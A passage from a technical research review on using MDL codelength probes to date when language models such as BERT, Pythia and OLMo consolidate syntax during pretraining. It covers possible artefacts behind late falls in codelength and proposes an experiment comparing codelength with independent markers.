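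Running both codes on the same vectors and labels would show which differences come from the method. Part-of-speech tags in the 160-million-parameter model would be a good test case, since both studies include that model and the last layer could be probed alongside the mixture.

### Larger models

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures codelength for syntactic labels across checkpoints of OLMo or any other autoregressive model above 410 million parameters. Recent MDL studies, such as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's, probe fully trained models. The closest work on larger models uses measures other than codelength.

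The noise-tolerance results for OLMo-2 1B need a correction for the scale of the vectors, which also bears on codelength. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports that the noise a probe for morally loaded words could tolerate fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed near 95%. After the vectors in each layer were rescaled to the same typical size at every checkpoint, tolerance instead rose from 13.8 to 15.0. Most of the apparent change after accuracy had saturated was therefore a change in the scale of the vectors.

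*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) estimates how much information the vectors in OLMo-2 models contain about tokens and their context throughout pretraining. It finds the two phases that information-bottleneck theory predicts, in which a network first gains information and then discards some of it. "Compression" in that work means discarding information about the input, so more compression doesn't imply shorter codes for syntactic labels.

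*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-1B using a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features from several checkpoints. On subject–verb agreement, the features that mattered most at early checkpoints mainly detected suffixes and irregular plurals. More abstract grammatical features became important later, although OLMo seemed to keep more of its simple detectors than Pythia did. The Pythia comparison uses checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so it can't show whether the shift came before or after codelength levels off at about 21 billion.

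## Why codelength can fall without a change in syntactic structure

The main reason to think that syntax keeps consolidating after the early plateau is that codelength falls while accuracy stays flat. But codelength also depends on the probe's confidence, the length of the vectors, the amount of labelled data, the probe's prior and optimiser, how well the vectors separate individual words, and which layer the probe reads. Any of these could explain a late fall or change when it appears to happen, and most are easy to test.

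### Confidence

Accuracy changes only when the probe's most probable label changes, whereas codelength also falls when the correct label's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Held-out loss falls in that case too, and measuring it takes only one ordinary probe. The main objection here is that codelength may show the same thing as loss while requiring more computation, rather than that the fall is spurious.

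Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compare held-out loss and online codelength on the learning curve. Held-out loss is the height of the curve at the full dataset size, while online codelength is the area under the curve up to that point, so codelength also reflects how quickly the loss fell.

They plotted the curve for part-of-speech tags on ELMo. The values below are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and the loss is per label.

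| ELMo layer | Loss, 461 labels | Codelength, 461 labels | Loss, 474,838 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

With 461 labels, layers 0 and 1 have almost the same final loss, but layer 1's codelength is 14% longer because its probes needed more labels to reach it. Codelength therefore also reflects how quickly probes learn, which final loss does not measure. On a full treebank, though, codelength mostly reflects final loss. In the large dataset, final loss times the number of labels is roughly 65–87% of the codelength, compared with less than 40% in the small one.

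Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared codelength with macro-F1, so the late fall in codelength they found for part of speech might also have appeared in held-out loss. The fall would still be meaningful, because greater confidence lowers held-out loss only when it is justified. A probe that gives the right label a probability of 0.01 incurs a loss of 6.6 bits on that word. Loss usually falls because the classes have moved further apart.

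The exception is when the probes at early checkpoints were underconfident, for example because their training ended too soon. A simple check is temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a trained probe's scores by the single factor that minimizes loss on development data. If this lowers the early checkpoint's loss to the later one's, the two probes differed only in confidence.

### Scale

Longer vectors make a probe's predictions more confident if its weights stay the same size. If every vector doubles in length, a score (logit) of 1 for the correct label becomes 2, and in a two-class task that label's codelength falls from 0.45 to 0.18 bits.

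Real probes can adjust their weights, so the size of the effect depends on what limits that adjustment, which in the online code is training. Voita and Titov train with Adam, which moves each weight by about the same amount per step whatever the norm of the vectors. Doubling the norm therefore roughly doubles how far each step moves the logits. This could matter most in the early blocks, where the probe has few labels and takes few steps.

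In the variational code, when the prior has a fixed width, scaling up the vectors can raise or lower the number of bits needed to encode a probe weight. Suppose the prior is a standard normal and the weight must be 3, specified to within 0.01 (one standard deviation). Encoding it takes 12.4 bits. If the vectors double in length, the weight must instead be 1.5, specified to within 0.005, which takes 8.5 bits. For a weight of 1, the same doubling raises the total from 6.6 to 7.1 bits, because the extra precision adds more bits than the smaller weight saves.

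The prior that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use avoids this problem. Each weight $w$ shares a scale $z$ with the other weights on the same input coordinate, and the prior is

$$\gamma(w,z) \propto \frac{1}{|z|}\,\mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, z^2)$$

The learned distribution has the same form, with $w \sim \mathcal{N}(z\mu, z^2\sigma^2)$. If a coordinate doubles, the probe can keep the same predictions by halving $z$, without changing $\mu$ or $\sigma$. The codelength of $w$ given $z$ depends only on $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so it stays the same. Halving $z$ doesn't add to the codelength either, because the factor $1/|z|$ gives every order of magnitude the same weight. A fully trained probe would therefore have the same codelength at any scale. Their probes trained for at most 30 passes, so scale could still have affected the codelength if training was incomplete.

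The obvious remedy is to standardise the vectors at each checkpoint. The weaker version divides all the vectors in a layer by one number to keep their typical length constant throughout pretraining. The stronger version also subtracts the average vector and divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, which can inflate coordinates that are mostly noise. Neither adds to the codelength, because Bob has all the vectors and can compute the statistics himself. If the late fall remains under the weaker version, overall growth of the vectors didn't cause it. If it remains under the weaker version but disappears under the stronger one, it came from a change in the relative size of coordinates, which is harder to dismiss as an artefact.

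Vector scale is probably a bigger risk for Pythia than for BERT, because BERT normalises the output of every layer, while each Pythia layer adds to a running sum that can grow. In OLMo-2 1B, rescaling the vectors alone reversed the late trend in noise tolerance.

### Dataset size

Whitney and colleagues show with a constructed example that the ranking of two representations can reverse as the amount of data grows. One representation is a noisy bit that usually equals the label. The other is a string of $d$ bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. With few labels, a probe does better with the noisy bit. With many more than $d$ labels, it can learn the positions exactly and make no errors with the string, but it still makes errors with the noisy bit.

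The same reversal occurs in the ELMo figures above, where layer 0 has the shortest codelength with 461 labels and by far the longest with 474,838. A probe can learn common words' tags from embeddings after a few examples, but telling the noun "walk" from the verb "walk" requires context.

If a study uses the same labels at every checkpoint, dataset size alone can't make codelength fall. It can change when in pretraining the fall appears, because a small dataset gives more weight to how fast the probe learns and a large one gives more weight to its final loss. Dataset size can also distort comparisons between tasks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had 115,812 training sentences for part of speech and 12,543 for dependency labels, so some of the difference between those two codelength curves could come from the amount of data.

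With the online code, a researcher can compare how codelength changes over pretraining at different dataset sizes without any extra training. The running total after each block is the codelength of a smaller dataset, so saving each block's codelength is enough to plot the trajectory for 5,000 labels, 50,000 labels and so on.

Whitney and colleagues go further and propose two measures that don't depend on the size of the dataset, provided it is large enough. Both start from a target loss $\varepsilon$ that the researcher accepts as solving the task. If $\ell(i)$ is the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on $i$ labels, surplus description length is

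$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\ \ell(i)-\varepsilon\right)$$

and $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is

$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{n : \ell(n) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Surplus description length is the number of extra bits used before the probe reaches the target, and sample complexity is the number of labels needed to reach it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a version that needs no target. They designed it for fine-tuning, to distinguish bringing out an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one, but it also works for probes. Excess description length is

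$$\mathrm{EDL} = L^{\text{online}} - n\,\ell_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{test}}$ is the final probe's loss on test data.

The 800-label example that introduced the online code shows the difference. Checkpoints A and B both end at a loss of 0.2 bits per label, but B gets there sooner. Suppose the researcher now adds 8,000 labels, and the loss stays at 0.2. With a target of 0.25 bits, the results are:

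| Measure | A, 800 labels | B, 800 labels | A, 8,800 labels | B, 8,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength (bits) | 500 | 370 | 2,100 | 1,970 |
| Surplus description length (bits) | 300 | 190 | 300 | 190 |
| $\varepsilon$ sample complexity (labels) | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Excess description length (bits) | 340 | 210 | 340 | 210 |

B's codelength is 74% of A's with 800 labels and 94% with 8,800, although the vectors have not changed. The other three measures also stay the same.

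Surplus description length would make late gains in learning speed more visible in a trajectory. On ELMo, with a target of 0.1 nats, layer 2's codelength is 24% longer than layer 1's, but its surplus is 2.6 times as large. But early checkpoints may never reach the target. ELMo's embeddings didn't reach it with all 474,838 labels, so Whitney and colleagues could only give a lower bound on their surplus. If the step 0 checkpoint also missed the target, there would be no baseline to divide by. A looser target would fix this but would hide any later reduction in loss below it, so it makes sense to report results for one loose and one strict target.

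Sample complexity would give a trajectory in labelled words, which are easier to explain than bits, but it moves in jumps. The ELMo values are 237,967 labels for layer 1 and 474,838 for layer 2, almost exactly double, probably because the search tried widely spaced sample sizes.

Excess description length would separate learning speed from final loss. It resembles the probe cost that Voita and Titov compute, except that it subtracts held-out loss instead of training loss. If checkpoint A's final probe overfitted to a training loss of 0.05 bits, the probe cost would rise from 340 bits to 460, but the excess description length would stay at 340.

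The excess can be low because syntax is easy to extract or because the probe has little to learn. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is zero when labels are random. By the rounded ELMo figures, the excess is about 12,000 nats for the embeddings, 15,000 for layer 1 and 23,000 for layer 2, so it is lowest for the embeddings even though they have the highest loss. Over pretraining, the excess could rise as syntax becomes available in the vectors and fall later as probes learn it faster. Researchers should always report it alongside held-out loss.

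### The probe's prior and optimiser

Because the prior shares one scale per input coordinate, it is insensitive to the length of the vectors, but not to their orientation. It gives a shorter codelength when the probe doesn't use whole coordinates. If a grammatical distinction is spread evenly over 50 coordinates, the probe's weights for all of them have to be encoded. If pretraining then rotates the vectors so that five coordinates contain the same distinction, the variational codelength falls, even though a linear probe could separate the classes equally well before the rotation.

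Adam also treats coordinates separately, so the online code could show a weaker version of the same effect. One test is to draw a single random rotation, apply it to the vectors at every checkpoint, and measure the codelength again. If the late fall came from alignment with the coordinates, it should disappear.

Incomplete probe training could also explain part of the fall, if the probes were further from convergence at early checkpoints than at late ones. Retraining them on three or four checkpoints for the 200 passes that Voita and Titov used would show how much of the fall it explains.

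The online codelength also depends on the learning rate. Donoway and colleagues point out that an aggressive learning rate can reach a lower final loss and still give a longer code, because the early predictions are worse. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several training algorithms, for instance with Blier and Ollivier's method of switching between models.

Voita and Titov's results were stable across ten probe settings, but they tested this on only one finished model. A setting could still favour late checkpoints over early ones. The simplest safeguard is to run both the variational and online codes. They have different weaknesses, so a late fall in codelength of similar size and timing in both is unlikely to come from the prior. The late fall in BERT was measured only with the variational code.

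### Word identity

For most words, the word itself is enough to predict the part of speech. If pretraining moves the vectors for occurrences of "teacher" closer together and further from those of other words, a probe needs fewer examples to learn that "teacher" is a noun. Codelength then falls, even though the model may handle context exactly as before.

This explanation fits BERT's late gains on nouns. Identifying which words are nouns is arguably part of syntax, but getting better at it is different from reorganising how the model represents structure.

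Control tasks, whose labels depend only on the word, give a first indication of whether word identity explains a fall in codelength. If codelength falls on both the control task and the real task, word identity has become easier to read. If it rises on the control task while falling on the real one, word identity is an unlikely explanation. Codelengths diverged in this way between ELMo's embeddings and its first contextual layer in Voita and Titov's results.

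Conditional probing is a more direct test, because it supplies the word's identity along with the vector. Hewitt and colleagues note that it can be combined with codelength. The quantity of interest is then the number of bits that the vector $h$ saves once Bob knows the word $w$:

$$L(y \mid w) - L(y \mid w, h)$$

If every checkpoint uses the same code for words, such as a fixed set of embeddings, the first term is constant, and the researcher only has to compute it once. Suppose the ordinary codelength falls from 120 to 100 kbits between two checkpoints, while $L(y \mid w, h)$ stays at 95. Then the whole fall comes from information that the word already provides.

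Unlike V-information, codelength can increase when the probe receives extra input, because a larger probe needs more training examples. A small or negative saving in codelength may therefore reflect the size of the probe. Filling the comparison probe's input with zeros, as in ordinary conditional probing, keeps the two probes the same size.

This objection applies less to dependency labels than to part-of-speech tags. The word "said" can head either a main clause or a subordinate one, so the word alone doesn't determine its dependency label. Clausal relations were also among the last to improve in BERT.

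### Movement between layers

If a probe always reads layer 8, its codelength can fall either because the model is learning a syntactic distinction or because a distinction already encoded at layer 6 is moving to layer 8. Codelength at layer 8 would rise if the distinction moved to another layer, which could be mistaken for the model losing it. Such movement is likely, because the layers that BERT probes drew on kept shifting until about step 500,000.

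A learned mixture of layers reduces this problem but makes the mixing weights harder to interpret. According to Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, the weights partly compensate for differences in vector length. Toshniwal and colleagues had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet, a model that predicts words in shuffled order, relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. Vectors in that layer are far shorter than those in the other layers, and Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the probe was only scaling them up.

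During pretraining, the same effect could look like information moving between layers. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to layers 2 and 8, so that its centre of gravity is 5. If the vectors in layer 8 double in length, the probe can keep their contribution the same by giving that layer half the weight of layer 2. The centre of gravity drops to 4, although no information has moved. Fayyaz and colleagues found that BERT's vectors have similar lengths in all layers, which makes it less vulnerable, but they only examined the finished model.

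They recommend either normalising each layer before mixing or probing each layer separately with codelength. They also compute a centre of gravity from the compression $c_l$ of each layer,

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_l l\,c_l}{\sum_l c_l}$$

which doesn't involve mixing weights. It is a blunt instrument for tracking movement, though, because every layer compresses the labels to some extent. Imagine a 12-layer model with embeddings, where compression is 15 at one layer and 10 at all the others. If the peak moves from layer 4 to layer 8, the centre of gravity moves by only 0.15.

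A better summary is the shortest codelength across all layers at each checkpoint. Specifying which of the 13 layers to use adds less than 4 bits to it. If codelengths in individual layers rise and fall while this minimum stays flat, the distinction has probably moved between layers without getting any easier to extract.

### A diagnostic table

The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounts for a late fall in codelength while accuracy stays flat. Dataset size is the exception, because it can change when codelength falls but can't cause the fall. Voita and Titov split codelength into data cost and probe cost.

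| Explanation | Held-out loss | Data cost | Probe cost | Control-task codelength | Standardised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Falls in step with codelength | Falls | Little change | No clear prediction | Fall remains |
| Scale | Falls if training or weights are limited | Falls | Depends on the prior | Falls too | Fall disappears |
| Dataset size | Checkpoints may rank differently with few and many labels | Larger share with more labels | Larger share with fewer labels | Also depends on size | No effect |
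| Prior or optimiser | Flat for an ordinary, fully trained probe | Little change | Falls | May fall too | Fall may shrink |
| Word identity | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Falls | Falls | Fall remains |
| Movement between layers | Falls in some layers, rises in others | As for loss | As for loss | No clear prediction | Fall remains in single layers |
| Syntax easier to extract | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Falls | Flat or rising | Fall remains |

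The explanations predict overlapping patterns, so some need their own test. Conditional probing is the best test for word identity. The best tests for the prior and optimiser are randomly rotating the representations, training the probe for longer and recomputing the codelength with the other code.

The published checkpoint studies ran few of these checks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues and van der Wal and colleagues divide each codelength by its value at step 0 and repeat the measurement over several pretraining seeds. These steps account for scrambled context and chance differences between runs, but not for the ways vectors can grow, rotate or separate words better after step 0. Both studies also mix the layers, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues track the centre of gravity, which gives some protection against mistaking movement between layers for learning. Gjinika and colleagues provide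 the best evidence on this movement because they probed every layer at every checkpoint, though with only one run per model size.

The main results of all three studies leave out held-out loss, the split of codelength between data and probe, control-task codelength, standardised vectors and conditional probing. Zhang and colleagues did report the codelength split for the MiniBERTas, but those are separate models rather than checkpoints.

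Scale is unlikely to explain the late fall in BERT's part-of-speech codelength, given the prior and BERT's normalised layers. Movement between layers is also unlikely, because the probe could still read the information after it moved to another layer. Confidence, incomplete probe training, alignment with the coordinates and word identity all remain possible explanations. Word identity is the most plausible, given the late gains in nouns.

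Some of the missing evidence would take almost no work to produce. The variational code computes the codelengths of the data and the probe separately during training, so anyone who kept the logs could plot both without training anything new. A control task or a conditional probe would require training one more probe per checkpoint. At 10 to 60 minutes per probe, each check would take 48 to 290 GPU hours for the 290 BERT checkpoints.

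## Comparing codelength with evidence from outside the probe

Checks for artefacts can rule out the probe's settings as the cause of a fall in codelength, but showing that the model has changed how it handles syntax requires an independent marker. This is a sign of syntactic development that doesn't depend on a probe trained on the same labels, such as whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. The researcher measures the marker on the same checkpoints, dates it with the same rule, and tests whether the codelength date predicts the marker's date better than the accuracy date does.

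One set of dates from a single run isn't enough to show that codelength tracks the marker better than accuracy does. Suppose accuracy saturates at step 10,000, codelength at step 40,000 and the marker at step 30,000. Codelength is closer to the marker, but so is any other measure that improves slowly. The test needs many dates, for instance one per grammatical relation. If the relations with late codelength dates also have late marker dates, and accuracy doesn't give the same order, then codelength predicts something about the marker that accuracy doesn't.

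A limited search found no study that makes this comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues ran both probes and benchmarks on the Pythia models. Their results would be a good starting point, but they read their codelength dates from curves by eye.

### Grammatical judgements in the MiniBERTas

Zhang and colleagues come closest to making this comparison, because they measured probe F1, online codelength and BLiMP accuracy on the same models. BLiMP tests a model without a probe. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

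All three measures improved fastest between 1 million and 10 million words of pretraining text and changed little after 100 million. Codelength did not predict BLiMP accuracy visibly better than F1 did, but the MiniBERTas are too widely spaced in pretraining size to reveal a modest advantage.

The BLiMP results also varied by phenomenon. Nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words. On questions and other constructions with a displaced phrase, 90% of the improvement took up to 100 million words, and no model learned the quantifier tests well. A test of codelength could use this variation, but only if each probing task matches a phenomenon. There is little reason to expect part-of-speech codelength, for example, to predict when a model starts rejecting ungrammatical questions.

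For individual BLiMP tests, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) checks whether the syntax tree recovered by a probe contains the link between words that the test depends on. Overall, it concludes that probing for syntax fails to explain BLiMP performance. That is discouraging, but a probe that can't rank different models might still show when a single model changes during pretraining.

### The lag in the output layer

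Early in training, markers based on a model's output may not show a distinction that the vectors already encode, because the output layer's weights also start out random.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this lag in Pythia. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's output counts as correct if "are" scores higher than "is". A linear probe predicts the subject's number from the same vector. The percentages below are for four types of agreement.

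| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet are" | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street appears" | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 | 97 |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60 | 63 | 48 | 90 | 99 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators likes" | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 | 79 |

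At step 512, the probe is nearly always right on the first task, while the model's output does no better than always choosing the same verb. Memorising nouns can't explain the probe's score, because the prompts with a given noun were either all in the training data or all in the test data. There is no such gap for reflexive pronouns, where the probe and the output improve together.

On the first two tasks, the output had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in the study, so the lag could be anything up to a few hundred steps. With relative clauses, the output never fully catches up with the probe. The final 6.9-billion-parameter model chooses the right verb only 75% of the time in sentences like the one in the last row, although a probe gets all of them right.

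The output layer doesn't fully explain the lag. When He and colleagues applied output layers from other checkpoints to the vectors from step 512, the best of the intermediate ones scored only 49% on the first task. The vectors evidently had to change before any of those layers could use them.

They also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. The output caught up with the probe by step 2,048 with the slowest setting and by step 1,024 with the others. Final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The probe predicted how common the next token was, so the experiment did not test syntax directly. But it shows that an optimiser setting can change the estimate of when a model learned something, if that estimate is based on the model's output.

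If codelength saturates before BLiMP accuracy in the first couple of thousand steps, that is weak evidence against codelength. This lag matters less for the fall in BERT's codelength after step 10,000, provided the test avoids constructions like relative clauses.

### Attention heads that follow syntax

Attention heads can provide evidence of syntax from inside the model, without relying on its output layer. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked heads that specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. They used the best head for each relation to predict which word each word depends on, and measured how often the prediction was right. They needed syntactic annotations only to choose and score the heads, so they had no classifier to train.

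In three BERT runs with different seeds, this accuracy jumped and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both events accompanied a steep drop in pretraining loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

Chen and colleagues date each event by the point where the curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \big([f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\big)$$

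Suppose the scores at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 are 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.42, and $\Delta$ is 5,000 steps. The break is at step 20,000, where the change in slope is 0.30. It marks the start of the improvement, whereas a saturation date marks the end. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives step 25,000, where the curve flattens most sharply. Neither version works well for a slow decline with no sharp bend, like the one in BERT's part-of-speech codelength. A threshold on the share of the total change is therefore a better common rule.

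This timing can be compared with the MultiBERTs results because both studies used batches of 256 sequences, 10,000 warm-up steps and similar text. Part-of-speech F1 converged by about step 10,000, before the attention heads specialised, and dependency F1 converged around step 100,000, well after they did. But these are different runs, and the MultiBERTs series has no checkpoint between steps 20,000 and 40,000, so both events that Chen and colleagues found could fall within that gap.

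The best reason to use this marker is that Chen and colleagues also intervened on it. When they added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically linked words and kept it on throughout training, the heads didn't specialise and the rise in BLiMP accuracy didn't occur. When they rewarded such attention throughout training instead, the loss was lower early on but the final model was worse. So more specialisation isn't always better, and across ordinary seeds its strength didn't correlate with the models' abilities. The marker may be more useful for finding when a model acquires syntax than for ranking finished models.

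### Features that stay important

Consolidation also includes stability, which attention and BLiMP scores don't measure directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* offers a marker for it. After training a crosscoder on the middle layer at several checkpoints, the researchers estimate what would happen if they set each feature to zero. The metric is

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{correct verb})$$

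and a feature's effect is the increase in $m$ when it is removed. Dividing the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the sum over all of them shows when the feature matters most.

In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens and then stayed stable, yet many important features were specific to the last checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens. A detector for prepositions had 99% of its effect at that checkpoint. A detector for the word "woman" had 55% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. OLMo-1B's activations also kept changing from 33 billion tokens to 3 trillion, although its accuracy mostly stayed the same.

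These results support the idea that the encoding of syntax keeps changing after behaviour has levelled off, but they don't show that codelength measures the change. The model could replace one set of features with another that is equally easy for a probe to use, and codelength would stay flat. The effects were also estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing the features, and people interpreted the features by looking at examples, which is partly subjective.

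A crosscoder trained on Pythia's checkpoints at steps 2,000, 10,000 and 143,000 would show whether features change more before or after step 10,000, where codelength levelled off in the smaller models. Training one on three checkpoints of a model this size takes roughly 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

### Words and parses in 7-billion-parameter models

Two studies of larger models are less independent, because both train on linguistic labels, but they help to interpret codelength.

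In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for a word's lemma (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. The probes predicted inflection easily from the earliest checkpoints, and their selectivity for inflection soon stabilized. With further training, lemma accuracy tended to fall while lemma selectivity gradually rose.

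Selectivity can rise while accuracy falls only if accuracy on the control task's random labels falls even more. For example, if lemma accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and control accuracy fell from 88% to 70%, selectivity would rise from 2 to 10 points. The rise means that arbitrary facts about word forms have become harder to extract at a faster rate than lemmas have, not that lemmas have become easier to extract.

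BERT's part-of-speech codelength may have fallen because words became easier to identify. In these two larger models, word identity seems to have become harder to decode during pretraining, so if their syntactic codelength fell late in training, that explanation would be much less plausible than it is for BERT. Testing this would require new probes, because Li and Subramani didn't measure codelength and their linear probes are regressions that don't output probabilities.

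In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B to parse sentences, starting from 24 different stages of its pretraining. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The model learned to write out each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between them. They repeated this for 33 languages.

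After the first 1,000 to 2,000 pretraining steps, more than 90% of words appeared correctly in the output, so later differences mostly reflect parsing rather than formatting. In English, auxiliaries, determiners, pronouns and coordinating conjunctions came first, then verbs, then nouns and adjectives, with proper nouns among the last. Subjects and simple modifiers came before objects, followed by most clausal relations. BERT's probes gave a similar order, with function words early and clauses late, so the order doesn't seem to depend on one architecture or on linear probes.

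Indirect objects stayed unstable in 30 of the 33 languages and clausal subjects in 29. Some of this instability is noise, because each point on a curve comes from a single fine-tuning run and the English test set has only 25 clausal subjects, so finding one more raises recall by 4 percentage points. But clausal subjects were also learned slowly in Czech, where the training data has 4,870 of them, which suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation.

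The test sentences are also on the public web. Matsuda and Asahara argue that any contamination should cancel out because every score comes from the same base model. That isn't quite right for checkpoints, since later ones have been trained on more web text. They cite earlier work that found no significant effect of contamination on parsing and only a possible one on part-of-speech tagging.

### The weights can become harder to compress

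The phrase "description length" also appears in research on the size of the network itself. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A network that needs more values is less compressible.

Over a large range of checkpoints, the required number of values grew as training went on. It rose in a straight line with the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, an estimate of how precisely the weights have to be specified ($R^2 = 0.98$). The underlying theory gives a two-part code whose excess length over the ideal code is

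$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

for $n$ examples, where $m$ is a second constant describing the shape of the loss around the solution. In classical statistics, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, which gives the familiar $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. Networks with redundant weights have a smaller $\lambda$.

Voita and Titov's codelength, by contrast, excludes the description of the network that produced the vectors, however complicated it is, because Bob already has the vectors. Pretraining can therefore make the weights harder to compress while making the labels shorter to encode. Suppose that between two checkpoints the number of rounding values rises from 16 to 64, so that each weight takes 6 bits instead of 4, while part-of-speech codelength falls from 200 to 100 kbits. These changes are consistent because the network has stored more about language in general and has made part-of-speech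 information easier to use.

Weight compressibility isn't a useful marker for syntax because it reflects everything the network has learned, including facts and vocabulary, with no way to isolate grammar.

### An experiment to compare the measures

BERT is the best model for a direct test because its codelength fell late and its attention heads provide a marker that researchers can manipulate. Five runs with different seeds, trained to step 300,000, would cover the period of interest. Saving checkpoints at step 0, every 1,000 steps up to 50,000, and every 10,000 steps after that would give 76 per run, or 380 in all. Based on Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' computing times, pretraining would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, and one probe per checkpoint would add 63 to 380 GPU-hours in total.

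The task should be dependency labelling, analysed separately for about ten common relations. With the online code, a single series of probes produces a codelength curve for each relation, along with accuracy and held-out loss. The comparison has to include loss, because if loss predicts the marker as well as codelength does, codelength isn't worth the extra work.

The main marker would be the accuracy of the best attention head for each relation, with the head chosen on one set of sentences and tested on another. The second would be BLiMP accuracy on matching phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement for the subject relation. The same dating rule, fixed in advance, would apply to every curve.

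The researcher then leaves out each of the five runs in turn, fits the relationship between each measure's dates and the marker's dates on the other four, and predicts the marker's dates in the run left out. Because there are only ten relations, the error bars should come from resampling relations as well as runs. The researcher must also include how often each relation occurs as a rival predictor, because common relations probably develop early on every measure, and codelength could appear to predict the marker's dates well just by reflecting frequency.

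A second set of runs would use Chen and colleagues' penalty to stop attention heads from specialising. The penalty also worsens the model's predictions in general, so these runs should be compared with normal runs at equal pretraining loss.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Codelength predicts the marker better than accuracy, loss and frequency do | Dating consolidation by codelength |
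| Codelength and loss do equally well, and both beat accuracy | Dating it by held-out loss, which takes less computation |
| Accuracy does as well as either | Dating it by accuracy |
| Codelength keeps falling long after both markers settle | Vocabulary or an artefact as the cause of the late fall, unless the markers are too coarse |
| Under the penalty, accuracy develops normally but codelength stays high | Codelength as a measure of something grammatical behaviour depends on |
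| Under the penalty, codelength falls as usual | Codelength as a measure of something else |

A pilot could avoid pretraining by using the ten public runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. However, F1 and codelength levelled off at about the same time in those models, so there may be little difference for a marker to explain. The runs also have no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, when agreement in the larger Pythia's output changed fastest.
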